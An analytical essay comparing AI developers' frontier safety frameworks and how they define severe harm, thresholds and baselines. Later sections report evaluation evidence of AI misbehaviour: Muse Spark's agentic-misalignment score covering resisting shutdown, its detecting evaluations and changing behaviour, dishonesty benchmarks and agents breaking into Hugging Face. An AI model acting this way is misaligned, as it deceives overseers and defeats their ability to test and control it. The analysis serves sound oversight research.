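The meaning of "severe" became more important in April 2026, when Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". For CBRN weapons, the tracked and critical levels involve the same kinds of people and scenarios and differ mainly in the amount of harm. A model at the tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk. At the critical level it also needs a safety case, and Google recommends a specific security standard for the model's weights.

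*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels because they prompt the company to act earlier, but criticises Google for not explaining how significant and severe harm differ in practice. Google now has safeguards that depend on the boundary between the two, but it has not disclosed where that boundary lies, so an attack that killed 200 people could count as either.

### Manipulation and "large scale harm"

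Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) presented this as the main change. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier.

A model reaches Google's level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory, and elsewhere in the document it describes the danger as misuse that could reasonably lead to "large scale harm".

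The two phrases mean different things. A scam that tricks ten million people out of five dollars each does harm on a large scale, but no victim loses much. Poisoning one family does severe harm on a small scale. Google presumably has in mind harm that is both widespread and serious, such as a model being used to swing a national election. That might kill nobody, and people would disagree about how much damage it had done. A threshold based on deaths would miss it, which is a good reason not to use one figure for every danger.

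Google argues against very costly security for manipulative models because the harm would develop more slowly than in other scenarios and society could defend itself. OpenAI had made a similar point about society's role, but Google, unlike OpenAI, counted manipulation among severe risks.

### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft traces its framework to the Commitments, but refers to "at-scale public safety risks" and threats to national security instead of severe risks. It rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The levels for CBRN weapons are below.

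| Level | What the model can do | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuse to answer questions about attacks, or give only information that is already public | Its usual rules for responsible AI |
| Medium | Give "some assistance" to an expert with PhD-level education who is developing a known threat | Its usual rules for responsible AI |
| High | Give "meaningful uplift" to such an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education, with a known one | Further review and mitigations |
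| Critical | Give "meaningful uplift" to an expert with a "highly dangerous novel threat", or make a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person | Further review and mitigations |

Microsoft's levels depend on the user's skill, the novelty of the weapon and the amount of help, but not on the number of victims. Only the phrase "highly dangerous" refers to the size of the harm, and Microsoft does not define it. The levels do not distinguish a known chemical that could kill a dozen people from a known virus that could kill a million.

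Even so, Microsoft says more than Google about what risk it will tolerate. It retests a model after adding safeguards and requires it to score low or medium risk. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk sufficiently, it promises to pause development and deployment. This policy sets a ceiling on residual risk, like the one OpenAI dropped in April 2025, and closely matches paragraph IV.

The table therefore shows that Microsoft would release a model that gives experts some help with known weapons, but not one that gives a science graduate meaningful help. It does not show how many extra attacks Microsoft would accept, since that number also depends on how many experts want to build such weapons. OpenAI's earlier method also relied on repeating capability tests, and OpenAI's objection to that method applies here too.

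The wording for CBRN weapons is the same as in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). In the 2026 revision, Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the capabilities it tracks, but set no levels for them because it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. The company now discusses improvements to the framework at least once a year instead of every six months. It used to repeat its in-depth assessment of a model at least every six months, but now does so when the risks change materially. It still does a lighter check at least every six months.

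### Amazon's two phrases

Amazon's framework describes the same thresholds in two ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes "significant harm to the public", which appears in the framework's overview. Other accounts quote "severe public safety risks", which appears on the next page, where Amazon sets out its Critical Capability Thresholds. Both phrases come from the same version of the document, so the difference does not reflect a change in Amazon's position.

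Amazon uses "significant" and "severe" interchangeably, whereas Google distinguishes them. If both companies meant the same thing by "significant", a model that could do significant but not severe harm with a chemical weapon would reach Amazon's critical threshold but only Google's tracked level. Neither company gives figures, so outsiders cannot check whether they mean the same thing.

Amazon's thresholds are more concrete than these phrases. A model meets the CBRN threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Any such weapon seems to count, however few people it would kill, so the threshold may be stricter than "severe" suggests. But "reliably" could exclude a model that helps only one novice in ten to succeed.

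In cybersecurity, a model reaches the threshold if it enables a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Only the threshold for automated AI research relies on the undefined word "severe". A model reaches it by replacing human researchers in developing models that "will pose severe risk".

Amazon promises not to deploy a model above a threshold until it has adequate safeguards. It makes no equivalent promise about development, although paragraph IV covers both. In its December 2025 survey, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks, but not in Amazon's.

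### Choosing a baseline

All three companies judge a model partly by how much it adds to what people could already do, so each needs a baseline. The baseline can be what was available at a fixed date or what is available when the company assesses the model. OpenAI uses a fixed date, comparing its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's earlier policy used 2023.

Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", such as internet search. It does not specify whether those tools include competitors' AI models. Microsoft's comparison explicitly includes models whose weights anyone can already download. Meta has a similar test for "net new" outcomes.

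Google DeepMind uses both a fixed baseline and one that depends on other public models. Its misuse thresholds compare a model with a world "without generative AI", so a model can reach a critical level even if every competitor's model is equally dangerous. When deciding whether to release the model, Google also considers what other public models can do. If they are just as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own model probably adds little risk. The fixed baseline at least ensures that Google examines the danger before it makes this argument.

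The baseline matters most when a company gives no figure. If a company set a limit of five added deaths a year, readers could ask for its estimate under each baseline and compare the results. Amazon's threshold depends on what counts as "material" help compared with public tools, so it shifts as those tools improve. If those tools include AI models, each stronger model on the market raises the amount of help the next one can give before reaching the threshold. The danger Amazon accepts could therefore grow for years without any change to its framework.

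### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, calls this problem "risk creep". Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that many models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain kind of attack causes one expected death a year. Five companies then release models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last. Each company allows itself to add at most one expected death a year to the existing risk, and each release adds 0.9.

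| Release | Deaths added to the current danger | Total deaths added since the start | Result with a moving baseline | Result with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 0.9 | 1.8 | Pass | Fail |
| Third | 0.9 | 2.7 | Pass | Fail |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 3.6 | Pass | Fail |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 4.5 | Pass | Fail |

With a moving baseline, expected deaths rise from one a year to 5.5, even though no company has exceeded its limit. The second company would have had to add safeguards or hold back its model if the baseline had been fixed.

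A fixed baseline works poorly if only some companies respect it. If the first four release their models anyway and the fifth holds back, the expected toll is 4.6 deaths a year instead of 5.5, so withholding the fifth model prevents less than a fifth of the expected deaths. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed standards could put careful developers at a disadvantage and may be unsustainable without rules for the whole industry. Fixed standards also don't account for changes unrelated to AI, such as laboratory equipment becoming cheaper.

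But a moving baseline has the same weakness as OpenAI's adjustment clause, since one irresponsible release can lower the standard for everyone. The Forum considers the choice unresolved. It suggests developers could promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as current practice, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That would discourage companies from undercutting one another, but it would not prevent risk creep, because all five companies in the example could have equally strict standards and still raise the toll to 5.5.

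### What capability wording can and cannot replace

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that companies can test models against them. Amazon describes controlled trials that measure how much a model helps with a task by comparing a group that uses it with a group that doesn't. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports on tests of the model for weapons knowledge, hacking and automated AI research. External reviewers agreed that the model was safe for public release with its safeguards in place.

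No comparable trial can measure the probability of a terrorist attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that numerical estimates of risk from frontier AI, where they exist, often come from asking experts. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds provide "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

Critics want more precision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI developers' safety practices, recommends that one company replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%, with many aspects missing or under-specified.

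Probabilities are hard to estimate, which is a good reason not to set a precise limit on the likelihood of harm. But this doesn't justify leaving "severe" undefined, because a company can decide how large a disaster must be to count as severe without knowing how likely it is. OpenAI set such a threshold in a footnote. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as a rough scale for large economic damage, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure, but notes that developers have no standard definition.

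A figure for severe harm would show whether a company is worried about dozens of deaths or millions, though it would not determine where to set a capability threshold and would be a poor measure of harm from manipulation. Google's framework needs a figure most, because its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all depend on the word "severe", as does the boundary between those levels and its new tracked levels.

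## Meta: catastrophic outcomes and a changed rule on stopping development

Unlike Google, Meta discloses which outcomes it wants to prevent. It released its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on 3 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and described it as in line with the Commitments (Meta, 2025). In that framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the highest level of risk if no safeguard could reduce that risk. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first framework on 7 April 2026, drops the explicit promise but keeps conditions for continuing development.

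Meta opens the 2026 version with a reference to "severe, large-scale outcomes", then says it focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines catastrophic outcomes as having large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects on humanity, but gives no number of deaths or amount of damage.

### From an outcome to a test

Meta calls its method "outcomes-led". The company first names a catastrophic outcome, then works with experts to describe threat scenarios, which are events that might be enough to cause it. For each scenario, Meta lists the capabilities a model would need, then tests whether its own model has them and could contribute to the scenario.

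One of Meta's catastrophic outcomes is the spread of known "medium-impact" chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small cell gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. To help the cell, a model would need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, among other things, and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts. Meta begins with sensitive tests designed to rule out danger. If a model does too well for Meta to rule it out, Meta moves on to more realistic tests, such as controlled trials with human participants.

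Meta argues that outcomes are a better basis for thresholds than capabilities because outcomes change less as the technology develops. In 2025 it added that using outcomes avoids overstating the danger of a skill that also has good uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says the outcomes in this kind of framework represent "the intolerable threshold". But Meta, like OpenAI, does not specify a likelihood for the harm it describes, so it does not say how large a chance of a chemical attack it would find intolerable.

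### Four criteria and two invented harms

Meta's framework covers only harms that meet four criteria. OpenAI adopted a similar list two months after Meta first published its own.

Two hypothetical cases show how the criteria work. In the first, a model coaches three people with no chemistry training to make a nerve agent, which they release in a crowded station, killing 2,000 people within an hour. In the second, a chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about heart medicine to tens of millions of people, causing 3,000 extra deaths a year for ten years.

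| Criterion | What it requires | Nerve agent | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meta can trace a path to the harm and simulate part of it | Yes: it can test the model's help with the laboratory work | Yes: it can ask the model the same medical questions |
| Catastrophic | The effects are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Yes: 2,000 deaths | Yes: 30,000 deaths |
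| Net new | Existing tools, apart from general-purpose AI, could not cause the harm in the same way, for example at the same scale or cost | Yes: the group could not have made the agent without AI | Yes: nothing else gives personal advice to so many people so cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the effects at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy them | Yes: the victims die within an hour | No: the deaths build up over years, and the developer can correct the model |

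The medical advice causes fifteen times as many deaths, but it falls outside the framework. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms do not meet its criteria because they unfold gradually or can be partly remedied. It calls these harms serious and says it deals with them through "other safety and integrity processes".

There is a good reason to treat the two harms differently. If someone notices the bad advice after a year, correcting the chatbot prevents 27,000 of the 30,000 deaths, whereas nobody can undo the release of a nerve agent. But extra deaths from heart disease, spread over many countries, are easy to miss. Paragraph II also makes no exception for slow harms. If 30,000 deaths count as severe, Meta's framework is missing a threshold at which the risk of them would become intolerable.

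Meta does not apply the fourth criterion very strictly. One of its catastrophic outcomes is large-scale fraud, including scams in which criminals slowly win a victim's trust. The losses accumulate one victim at a time, much like the deaths in the second example. Meta may consider them irremediable because victims seldom recover their money, but it does not explain its reasoning.

The third criterion is stricter than in 2025, when Meta asked whether existing tools and resources, which could include other AI models, could already produce the outcome. Meta now excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, which removes that source of risk creep from its choice of outcomes.

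### The two sets of thresholds

Both versions have three levels of risk.

| Level | 2025: what the model does | 2025: response | 2026: what the model does | 2026: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | "Stop development" | Could substantially contribute to a scenario during continued development; or, if released, could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | "Develop with Mitigations" |
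| High | Gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it | "Do not release", and reduce the risk to moderate | Could substantially contribute to a scenario if released | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | Gives no significant help | "Release" | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | "Deploy" |

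In 2025 Meta said that a model uniquely enables a scenario if it is "an essential controlling factor" and the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asked what would happen if another model, or a small group of human experts, could enable the same scenario. On a literal reading, Meta's model would not be critical if a rival's model were just as helpful. Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk had the same weakness.

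Such a model might not have been high-risk either, since that level covered models that gave significant help but did not enable a scenario. A very dangerous model could therefore meet neither level's definition because another model matched it. The Center for AI Policy also objected that some thresholds required a model to have all the capabilities for a scenario, so a model that helped with a single important step could fall below them.

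Meta now says a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor". Two equally helpful models would both meet that test, and a model that helped with only one stage of the work might too. This closes the gap and is the clearest way the new version is stricter.

The change is smaller than Meta's summary suggests. In its change log, Meta says "substantially contribute" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both the high and critical levels. But the high level previously depended on "significant uplift", which is similar to a material contribution, and "uniquely enable" remains in the second half of the critical definition.

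### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta's 2025 promise to stop development included a procedure for models that appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario. Meta would pause development, allow only a small number of experts to use the model, and add what safeguards it could. It would then investigate whether anything else would prevent the scenario from leading to the catastrophe.

Meta did promise to pause development, and in December 2025 METR still listed it among the companies with conditions for halting development. But Meta could end a pause by revising its scenarios as well as by finding adequate safeguards. Suppose a model could help novices make a nerve agent, but they still would not know how to spread it. Meta would add spreading the agent to its framework as a new scenario and test the model again. If the model could not help with that step, Meta could move the model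 down to the high risk level and resume work. If no barrier remained, the pause would last until Meta had found adequate safeguards.

Four months later, Meta removed the words "stop development" from its description of what it would do with a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. It will now continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", and does not define "acceptable". Elsewhere in the document, Meta sets firmer conditions, saying it will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and has safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also acknowledges that a critical model needs security too tight for active development, because too many people would have to work with the model.

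If the firmer wording governs, Meta would still have to stop when it had no adequate safeguard, as paragraph IV of the Commitments requires, even though the new label sounds more permissive. But if "acceptable levels" governs, Meta could decide that a risk above moderate was acceptable and carry on. Under the old wording, outsiders at least knew what to expect if safeguards failed, whereas now they would have to rely on Meta's judgement that its conditions were met.

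Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and did not mention that the company had removed "Stop". The change log records the removal but gives no reason for it, although Meta promises in the framework to justify its changes, in line with the Commitments. Anthropic gave a much longer explanation of its own retreat from a promise to pause.

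### Other changes in both directions

Meta has widened the range of models its framework covers. The 2025 framework's glossary included only models that exceed the most advanced ones, although its introduction also mentioned models that match them. The framework now covers any new or substantially modified general-purpose model that Meta is developing for deployment and trains with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations is also covered if it is likely to be more capable than existing ones in a dangerous area.

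Meta also promises to publish a safety report with each major release and to protect employees who report breaches. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk now assign risk levels and decide on releases, decisions that the 2025 version left to an unnamed leadership team. This makes it clearer who is responsible, although both work for the company that wants to release the model.

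Meta has loosened its rules on access. Its 2025 rules limited access to a core research team for a high-risk model and to a few experts for a critical one. Meta now promises "heightened access controls" at both levels without limiting access to a particular group.

Replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" may matter less than it seems. Under the 2025 version, Meta was already supposed to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, and could then release it. Meta might also be able to manage a danger in a closed release that it could not mitigate in an open one. It can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to answer dangerous questions.

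### "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss"

The three cyber outcomes in the 2026 version all involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Meta does not say how many casualties or how large a loss would qualify, and it does not define "medium-impact" or "high-impact" weapons.

In 2025, Meta's first cyber outcome was an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, regardless of the damage. The new version covers targets with only typical protection, which makes the scenario easier to meet, but it requires the attack to cause casualties or financial loss. Meta's example of such an attack, holding one company to ransom or stealing its most valuable secrets, falls far short of devastating effects on humanity.

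The missing figures affect at least one of Meta's tests. A model reaches the high risk level if it helps produce a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Meta defines both "critical" and "popular" by whether the attack could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Suppose the attack would cost the software's users $50 million. That is a significant loss for most businesses, but it is one four-thousandth of $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's figure for severe harm. Two Meta assessors could therefore disagree about whether the model was high-risk.

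Meta is much more precise about test scores. In one set of simple hacking challenges, it gives a model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, Meta rates it as moderate risk or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats it as high-risk and will not deploy it before it has taken harder tests. Outsiders can check a result against that rule, but they cannot work out how much damage Meta is trying to prevent.

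### Loss of control as an outcome

Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The framework currently covers two ways this could begin. Meta might become unable to judge a model's safety before release, or unable to monitor the model in use.

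Neither is a catastrophe by itself. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because a system that nobody controls would not always work as intended. Its method differs here because the outcome it names is the failure of a safeguard rather than the damage that might result. This is a sensible way to get an early warning, but like the ministers' example of evading human oversight, it does not specify how much harm to expect.

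The first tests are fairly simple. One checks whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, and another checks whether it can pursue a second, competing task without doing the main one much worse. Models that pass any of these face harder tests of whether they can, for example, do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evade monitors. Meta measures what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

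The list of dangers for further research still includes nuclear and radiological weapons, AI-controlled drones, and a gradual loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI until they can no longer check its decisions. Like the bad medical advice, such a loss of control could do enormous damage without a single sudden event.

### Muse Spark under the new rules

Meta published the new framework alongside its assessment of Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to its threat scenarios. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. It judged that these measures reduced the risk to moderate or lower,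 and released the model.

In the framework's example of what Meta considers adequate, a model responds safely to at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test of refusals on biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get past its safeguards. Muse Spark, with its safeguards, refused 98% in the ordinary test. The 40% threshold is low, since a model could meet it while responding unsafely to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta says it may demand more from more dangerous models.

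Meta's example limit for models with certain capabilities is a score of 50% on a test of "agentic misalignment", which covers harmful behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit after finishing Muse Spark, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose 50% before or after seeing the result.

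Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This is a problem for Meta, which counts losing the ability to evaluate its models as a catastrophic outcome. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Meta admitted that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out that a model is sophisticated enough to make an assessment look credible.

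Muse Spark did not reach the critical level, so it did not test the new rule on development. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had postponed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews. The report does not connect the delay to any threshold in the framework.

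Zuckerberg argued that companies have good reason to be careful because they would face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm. In October, when Meta released a later model, Muse Wonder, he again placed responsibility for safety on the individual laboratory, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Fear of lawsuits may well discourage ordinary harms, but it is a weaker restraint on catastrophes, because victims might struggle to prove that a model contributed and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

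## The smaller signatories, and those that published nothing

All twenty signatories agreed to the same paragraph II, but the frameworks they published differed. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to other businesses, wrote mainly about everyday harms such as biased hiring and insecure code. NVIDIA's framework listed unlawful discrimination alongside weapons of mass destruction. xAI and Magic relied on test scores, while Naver and G42 covered dangers similar to those in the larger companies' frameworks. By METR's count, eight signatories still had no framework at the end of 2025.

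### Cohere's objection to starting with catastrophe

In the first version of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) rates four example harms for likelihood and severity. A model that summarises CVs for a recruiter might treat some applicants unfairly. Cohere rates both the likelihood and severity of this as high, since it is well documented and could keep someone from getting a job. It rates insecure code medium to high on both. Cohere thinks its customers' staff are unlikely to use a model to write malware or stories about child sexual abuse, because businesses control how employees use their tools. But it rates the severity of malware as high to very high, and of child abuse material as very high.

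These ratings fit a reading of "severe risks" in paragraph II as a high overall level of risk. But Cohere does not explain how to combine its two ratings, so readers can't tell whether it considers a likely harm of high severity worse than an unlikely one of very high severity, or at what point either would be intolerable.

When it announced the framework on 11 February 2025, Cohere (2025) said that it focuses on real-world risks that are "known, measured, or observable". In the framework, Cohere objects to the approach most other signatories took, which was to set thresholds for "catastrophic or severe" risks such as nuclear weapons and self-replication. It says that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". As an example, it criticises research on biological weapons for considering only access to information and not the other steps in an attack,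 and for failing to compare models systematically with the internet.

The criticism was reasonable in early 2025, and some of it still is, because Anthropic's laboratory trial was ambiguous and there is still no consensus on how to model the risks. But paragraph II asks companies to set thresholds in advance, which means before there is a disaster to observe. If a recruitment tool turns out to be biased, its developer can correct it and the employer can reconsider the applicants, but waiting to observe an engineered epidemic would be too late.

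Cohere's test also covers more dangers as time passes. An AI system breaking into a company on its own initiative was speculation in February 2025. It became an observed event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company that applied the test consistently would have to consider it.

Cohere has a rule for deciding when a model is acceptable, which it calls its "bright line". A model is ready to launch if tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". The chief scientist makes the final decision, with authority from the chief executive.

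Suppose Cohere's current model refuses 98% of requests for malware and the next one refuses 97%. Cohere might reasonably call the difference insignificant. But if each of the next ten releases were one point worse than the last, the refusal rate would fall to 88% without any release showing a significant regression. This is another form of risk creep, in which the baseline moves because the company compares each new model with its previous one.

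The rule also detects only changes in what Cohere tests. A new model that could now guide a beginner through growing a virus would show no regression in bias or code security, and would probably look like an improvement on a test of scientific knowledge.

### NVIDIA's score for every kind of harm

The chipmaker NVIDIA also releases AI models. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) say that the company is not currently developing frontier models, which they define as models that exceed the most advanced ones. The Commitments' definition also includes models that match the most advanced ones. NVIDIA published a framework anyway, reasoning that its existing method could identify dangerous capabilities if they emerged.

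NVIDIA's framework lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and "at-scale discrimination". NVIDIA derives its principles for trustworthy AI from human rights and law, and aims to make very different risks "directly comparable". Unlike Cohere, it does not justify its list by questioning the evidence for catastrophe.

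NVIDIA rates a hazard's likelihood, severity and observability from 1 to 4 each, then multiplies the ratings to get a score between 1 and 64. Severity combines how long the hazard lasts with how quickly it begins. Observability combines how hard it is to detect with how hard it is to predict. The table applies the method to two hazards, using invented ratings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Observability | Score |
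|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Very low: 1 | Permanent (2) and instantaneous (2): 4 | Hidden (2) and random (2): 4 | 16 |
| A model screens out job applicants unlawfully | High: 4 | Permanent (2) and gradual (0.5): 2.5 | Hard to detect (1) and uniform (1): 2 | 20 |

Discrimination scores higher, even though the weapon gets the maximum for severity and observability. No hazard with a very low likelihood can score above 16. The formula also leaves out the number of victims, so a weapon that killed ten people could get the same score as one that killed a million.

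The framework's example is a model that can spread disinformation. Its risk score falls from 49 to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds an invisible watermark to its output. The 49 must be illustrative, because the published ratings can't produce it. The two highest possible scores are 64 and 48.

Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact size of a score "does not provide much insight" and consider comparisons between risks far more valuable. That makes sense for an engineer deciding which problem to fix first, but a threshold has to separate tolerable risks from intolerable ones, and the scoring method sets no score at which a risk becomes intolerable.

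NVIDIA does subject every frontier model to closer scrutiny by placing it in the highest of five risk categories, which requires a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Ordinary safeguards don't lower a model's category, but NVIDIA can lower it by technically restricting the model to uses the company has already tested. The head of a business unit is then responsible for approval.

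### What an xAI test score reveals about severity

In a draft dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) proposed to limit models' scores on certain benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) but had not yet chosen the limits. For a test of practical virology, the draft gave a placeholder limit of "X% (e.g. 15%)" alongside expert virologists' average score of 22.1%. In the finished framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) kept the virology test without a limit and set limits on two other measures. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

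MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model passes xAI's threshold if it lies in less than half of the tests, but this rate doesn't measure how much harm the lies would do. A model that lied 5% of the time, always about whether it had switched off its monitoring, would pass, even though it would be far more dangerous than one that failed by lying 55% of the time, always about trivial matters.

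xAI argued that loss-of-control scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", so it measures tendencies that might make them more likely, such as deception. This is a sensible reason to test for honesty, because people can supervise an honest model more easily. It doesn't explain why a model that lies almost half the time under pressure should be acceptable. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the risk of disaster from AI systems whose aims differ from what people intended.

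The limit on restricted questions is closer to a real danger. xAI developed the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and worked with it and other experts to identify which steps towards a weapon its models should refuse to help with. But if a model answers 4% of such questions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who asks a question in 25 different ways has about a 64% chance of getting an answer. Whether that answer leads to an attack depends on many other factors.

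In August 2025 xAI also had a figure for harm, focusing on requests that pose a real risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This is much lower than OpenAI's figure for severe harm, so the hypothetical attack that kills 1,000 people would clearly meet xAI's threshold but probably not OpenAI's.

xAI therefore had two of the things that most frameworks lack, a number for harm and a precise pass mark. What it lacked was any link between them. It gave no estimate of how likely a model that answers 1 in 20 restricted questions is to contribute to 100 deaths, and no reason why the limit was not 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

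In December, xAI (2025) kept both test limits but replaced its figure for harm with the definition in a new Californian law. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no numerical thresholds. xAI (2026) now assigns risks to tiers that it does not describe, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also promises to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable, which brings it closer to paragraph IV. But the old pass marks, even if badly chosen, gave outsiders something definite to check.

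### Magic, Naver and G42

METR groups Magic with xAI because both rely heavily on benchmarks. xAI's two limits apply to how a model behaves, so a low score is good. Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* instead uses benchmarks to measure how proficient a model is, and a high score is a warning. According to METR, Magic also promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models.

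Magic describes those capabilities in words. For biological weapons, it requires strong safeguards if a non-expert could use the model to make "a viable pandemic agent". This description is a better guide to severity than a benchmark score, because a pandemic implies very many victims. Magic may raise its benchmark threshold if public evidence shows that more proficient models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The board must approve the change, with input from external advisers.

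G42, from the United Arab Emirates, tracks biological threats and cyberattacks. A model reaches one of its biological thresholds if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. G42 promises to define a higher threshold, with stronger safeguards, if a model reaches an existing one. Outsiders review its framework every year. South Korea's Naver covers loss of control and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. Naver's list of dangers is as narrow as those of the largest laboratories, but METR found no capability thresholds in its framework.

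### METR's comparison of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, including protection of model weights and plans for updating the document, and quoted relevant passages. Three of the elements correspond closely to paragraphs II and IV: capability thresholds, which appeared in nine frameworks; conditions for halting deployment, also in nine; and conditions for halting development, in eight.

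The two groups of nine are not the same companies, and only six companies had all three elements.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
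| Cohere | No | No | No |

The results depend on METR's definitions. METR defines a condition for halting as a commitment to stop if "capabilities of concern" emerge before the company has suitable safeguards. Cohere's bright line is a promise to investigate and fix any drop in performance before it launches a model. This is a condition for release, but it does not meet METR's definition because it concerns regressions, not dangerous new capabilities. METR does count xAI as having capability thresholds, although the two limits xAI had set by then were on honesty and refusals. A model could meet both and still be highly capable of helping with a weapon.

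Counting elements also gives a weak promise the same credit as a strong one. Google and Amazon each get one mark, although Google's critical levels depend on an undefined "severe scale" and Amazon's threshold for weapons describes a fairly concrete ability. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the quality of the same twelve companies' frameworks and found much larger differences, with scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Cohere scored low partly because the assessment was about managing catastrophic risk and Cohere had decided to focus on other things.

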